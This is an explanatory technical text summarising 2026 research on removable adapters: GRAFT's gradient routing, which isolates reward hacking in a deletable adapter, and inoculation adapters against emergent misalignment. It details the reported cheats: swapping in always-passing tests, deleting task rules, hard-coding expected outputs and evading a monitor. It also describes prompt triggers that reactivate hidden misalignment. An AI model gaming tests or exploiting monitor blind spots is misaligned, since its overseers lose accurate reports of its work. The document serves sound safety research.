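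A core with no virology knowledge can still use virology documents supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. Models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. A company that hosts the core can restrict access to its virology documents to the laboratories vetted to use the module, but if it publishes the core, anyone can supply whatever papers they can find.

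## Adapters trained to be discarded

Some developers train part of a model to learn an unwanted behaviour, then delete that part to remove the behaviour. Comparing the model before and after the deletion shows whether this worked.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A common remedy is to run a monitor, a program that checks for cheating, and penalise every answer it flags. But any kinds of cheating the monitor misses still earn the full reward, and the model can learn those instead. The paper's method, GRAFT, doesn't change the reward and uses the monitor only to decide which weights each answer updates.

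### A training step in GRAFT

GRAFT applies gradient routing to adapters on a frozen base model. It adds two small feed-forward branches to every layer, a retain adapter R to keep and a forget adapter F to delete. The layer's feed-forward part then outputs

MLP(x) + R(x) + F(x)

where MLP is the base model's own feed-forward part. Neither adapter is low-rank. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each has about 28 million weights. A training step goes as follows:

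1. With both adapters on, the model writes several answers to each problem in the target task. With only the retain adapter on, it also answers problems from an anchor environment, a similar task that leaves no room for cheating.
2. The monitor flags the target answers that it classifies as cheating.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each target answer. This is its reward minus the average reward of the unflagged answers to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards for that problem.
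4. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength. The other target answers update both adapters, and the anchor answers update only the retain adapter.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem: a cheat that the monitor flags, an honest solution and two wrong answers. The average reward of the three unflagged answers is 1/3.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage before dividing | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
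|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cheat | 1 | 2/3 | None | Double |
| Honest solution | 1 | 2/3 | Normal | Normal |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −1/3 | Normal | Normal |

The advantages that reach the retain adapter add up to zero. If the average had included the cheat, it would have been 1/2, and those advantages would have added up to −1/2. Ward and colleagues found that such an imbalance made the model less stable when the forget adapter was off.

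The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter misses. Without it, training would reinforce flagged cheats more weakly than undetected ones, so flagging would act as a hidden penalty. The anchor problems train the retain adapter to work alone, much as GRAM trains its core without the modules.

### Deleting the cheating from an 8-billion-parameter model

In the main experiment, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by adding 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. It returned one file with its solution and another with the test for that solution, and earned the reward if the solution passed the test it returned. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

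Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model so that it cheated occasionally, and then compared several ways of continuing with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Answers that cheat (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7 |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged answers | About 26 |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6 |
| Same adapters without routing, forget adapter deleted | About 22 |

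Under the penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule that each number be used once. The monitor missed all of this, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the model was honest.

GRAFT's model also got better at the real task. With the forget adapter deleted, it solved 79.2% of problems on a version of the task that made cheating impossible, up from 60.2% before reinforcement learning. The gain is 19 percentage points, although the paper's text says roughly 16. Training on the anchor problems alone improved the model only slightly.

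The forget adapter learned more than one way to cheat. On a set of programming problems from outside the training task, the model cheated on 40% of answers with both adapters on, mostly by writing the expected test results into its code, which it had no chance to do in the training task. Deleting the forget adapter reduced this to 10%, close to the 11.5% before reinforcement learning. But in four of five versions with less familiar instructions, the forget adapter hardly changed the rate of cheating, and deleting it lowered the model's score on the task by 3 to 7 points.

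### Why the control without routing matters

In the control run, Ward and colleagues used the same two adapters but let every answer update both of them. The resulting model did as well as GRAFT's on the real task, but it still cheated on about 22% of answers after they deleted the forget adapter. A developer who adds a removable part to hold a behaviour must therefore also train the model in a way that puts the behaviour there.

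Adding adapters to the same matrix makes this problem worse. If two adapters add Δ₁ and Δ₂ to a matrix W, the layer uses W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. Changing an entry of Δ₁ affects the output in the same way as changing that entry of Δ₂, so the two updates have identical gradients. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ were unrestricted matrices that started at zero, every unrouted answer would change both equally, and deleting one adapter would leave half of the combined update. Each low-rank adapter instead learns its update through its own A and B matrices, which weakens the effect.

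Ward and colleagues suspect that this is why low-rank adapters separated the behaviours less well in their experiments. Feed-forward branches differ from these adapters because each branch has its own nonlinear step. Roland and colleagues found that the shape of the modules hardly mattered in GRAM, so the adapters' disadvantage may depend on how much of the training is unrouted.

### Cheating that the monitor misses

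With GRAFT, the 8-billion-parameter model never used the two kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, even before the deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest that replacing the test already earned the full reward, so the model had little to gain from exploring other tricks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the forget adapter would also have absorbed undetected cheating.

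Six small tasks with a 135-million-parameter model test this better, because in some of them the model kept producing undetected cheats throughout training. In one task, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. On questions about colour, the reward function gives extra reward for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and the monitor detects all of them except "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method tested, and the model still improved on the real tasks, though often less than with a penalty.

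GRAFT's success depended on which cheats the monitor could detect. On an addition task with the same four words, the monitor normally catches "indeed" and misses answers that contain only the other three. When the researchers swapped which group the monitor caught, GRAFT's model cheated about 60% of the time. Before training, about four-fifths of the model's cheats on this task were in the group the monitor now missed. The same swap did little harm on two other tasks, where the monitor would still have caught 41% and 67% of the early cheats. Random misses did less harm. Even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the cheats it could recognise, GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably.

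The method can also fail to teach the task. In one version of a sorting task, the model could not distinguish which prompts rewarded cheating, so it tried to cheat on all of them and produced no correct answers to learn from. Omitting anchor training reduced performance on the real task to almost zero in two of the six small tasks, but made no significant difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

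### A 32-billion-parameter model told to cheat

Ward and colleagues also tested a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using records of AI agents working on programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labelled. They trained only the forget adapter on the labelled records, and both adapters on nearly all the others.

The researchers then gave the model 99 new tasks and told it to get past the checks by cheating. With the forget adapter deleted, it never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks, and the control without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

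Without that instruction, most methods led to cheating on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the control solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT. A developer who tested only under ordinary conditions might have concluded that routing was unnecessary. Each result comes from a single training run, and a model with a true cheating rate of about 3% could show no cheating on 99 tasks. Ward and colleagues add that refusing to cheat when told to cheat may not be desirable in practice, because the model is not following its user's instructions.

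### Supplying the behaviour before training

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put the unwanted trait into a separate adapter before the main training begins. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a low-rank adapter, the inoculation adapter, on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a new task adapter on data that shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
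3. Discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

The frozen adapter already supplies most of the unwanted trait, so the task adapter has little of it left to learn. This dependence is intentional, although the same kind of dependence left the chemistry adapter incomplete when the company removed the virology adapter.

The method grew out of inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out after training. Both methods aim to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. Riché and colleagues compared them in nine setups.

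| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | French | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
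| Qwen3, 32 billion | Advertising products | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion, without instruction tuning | Capital letters | Flattering agreement with the user |

On average, the inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than inoculation prompting did, but the model also learned less of the wanted one. The task adapter had learned part of the wanted trait in a form that worked only with the other adapter attached. To reduce this, Riché and colleagues tried a gated version, in which the inoculation adapter contributes

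B(g(x) ⊙ Ax)

g(x) is a list of r numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies it entry by entry with Ax. Training adjusts g, so the adapter can act strongly on some tokens and weakly on others. Another version also multiplies the task adapter's r numbers by 1 − g(x). The gated versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one.

The averages have wide confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage over prompting is uncertain. Riché and colleagues chose the last three setups because prompting should fail in them, which favours the adapters. On the other hand, in the four misalignment setups they reported the best of three prompts but trained only one inoculation adapter per setup.

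The cipher shows most clearly what an adapter can do that a prompt can't. It moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9 and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The model couldn't do this on request, so inoculation prompting, which instructed it to use the cipher, failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its task data contained no plain French.

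Riché and colleagues also ran a control that served a similar purpose to Ward and colleagues' run without routing. When they replaced the inoculation adapter with random weights of the same overall size, the model learned the unwanted trait about as strongly as it did with no adapter. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced this learning somewhat, but much less than the inoculation adapter did.

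### Traits that return in particular contexts

A trait that no longer appears in ordinary tests may still return under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The trained model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but to 22% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code.

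Inoculation prompting can create new triggers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led GPT-4.1 to say its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question had a particular format. They then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models gave the name in at most 1% of answers when tested without that instruction, but almost every time when tested with it. They often gave the name even after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) examines the related explanation that a fixed training prompt ties whatever the model learns to that prompt, so removing it hides the trait.

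A trait tied to an inoculation adapter should be harder to trigger, since no prompt can reattach a deleted adapter. Riché and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. None of these asked for the unwanted trait. To separate a new trigger from a weakness that the model already had, they define

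strength = (rise in the trained model) − (rise in the untrained model)

where each rise is the increase in the trait compared with a neutral prompt. If a prompt raises misaligned answers from 2% to 12% in the trained model and from 1% to 4% in the untrained one, the strength is 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points.

In the three setups that Riché and colleagues used for their main comparison, inoculation prompting created many strong triggers, and the plain inoculation adapter created none that they could detect. The gated version had weak triggers in one setup, and the version that also gates the task adapter had clear ones in two. An automated auditor searched for other harmful prompts in two of the setups. With either the plain or the gated adapter, the prompts it found did not significantly raise misalignment above the untrained model's level, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

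Direct requests for the unwanted trait still worked after every version of the method, and worked better than on a model trained only on harmless data. The researchers suspect that any fine-tuning partly undoes the model's training to refuse. Developers therefore need to test both prompts that request the trait and prompts that don't. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measures these separately, as leakage under prompts that don't ask for the trait and as a trigger rate under the inoculation prompt and close variants of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues for the same testing after direct edits to a model's weights, because a trigger prompt brought back a disposition that such an edit had suppressed.

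### Choosing between the two methods

To use an inoculation adapter, a developer has to know the unwanted trait in advance and have examples of it. The developer does not have to label the task data, and the examples do not have to resemble the task. Adapters trained on unrelated conversations suppressed the trait about as well as adapters trained on the task's own questions.

GRAFT suits a developer who expects cheating but can't predict its form, because the forget adapter learns the behaviour as it appears and needs no examples beforehand. But GRAFT needs a monitor that detects some of the cheating during training, and what the forget adapter learns from the detected cases must generalise to the undetected ones.

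With either method, discarding the adapter can also remove some of what the developer wanted the model to learn. In GRAFT, unflagged answers update both adapters, so some useful skill may end up in the forget adapter. With an inoculation adapter, the wanted trait may come to depend on the discarded adapter.

Ward and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-32B. They trained an inoculation adapter on the labelled cheating, then a task adapter on the rest. GRAFT did better, which suggests that letting the disposable adapter keep learning helps, though this result also comes from a single training run. Riché and colleagues used only supervised training, so how well their method works in reinforcement learning is unknown.

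The virology company might use an inoculation adapter if its training papers mixed diagnostic methods with ways of making a virus more dangerous. It would train the inoculation adapter on the dangerous methods, attach it while the virology adapter learned from the papers, and then discard it. The virology adapter might then learn the diagnostics and little about the dangerous methods. The base model stays frozen, so it would keep any dangerous knowledge it already had. The company would also have to test whether fine-tuning could bring the dangerous methods back, because both groups of researchers tested their models only with prompts.
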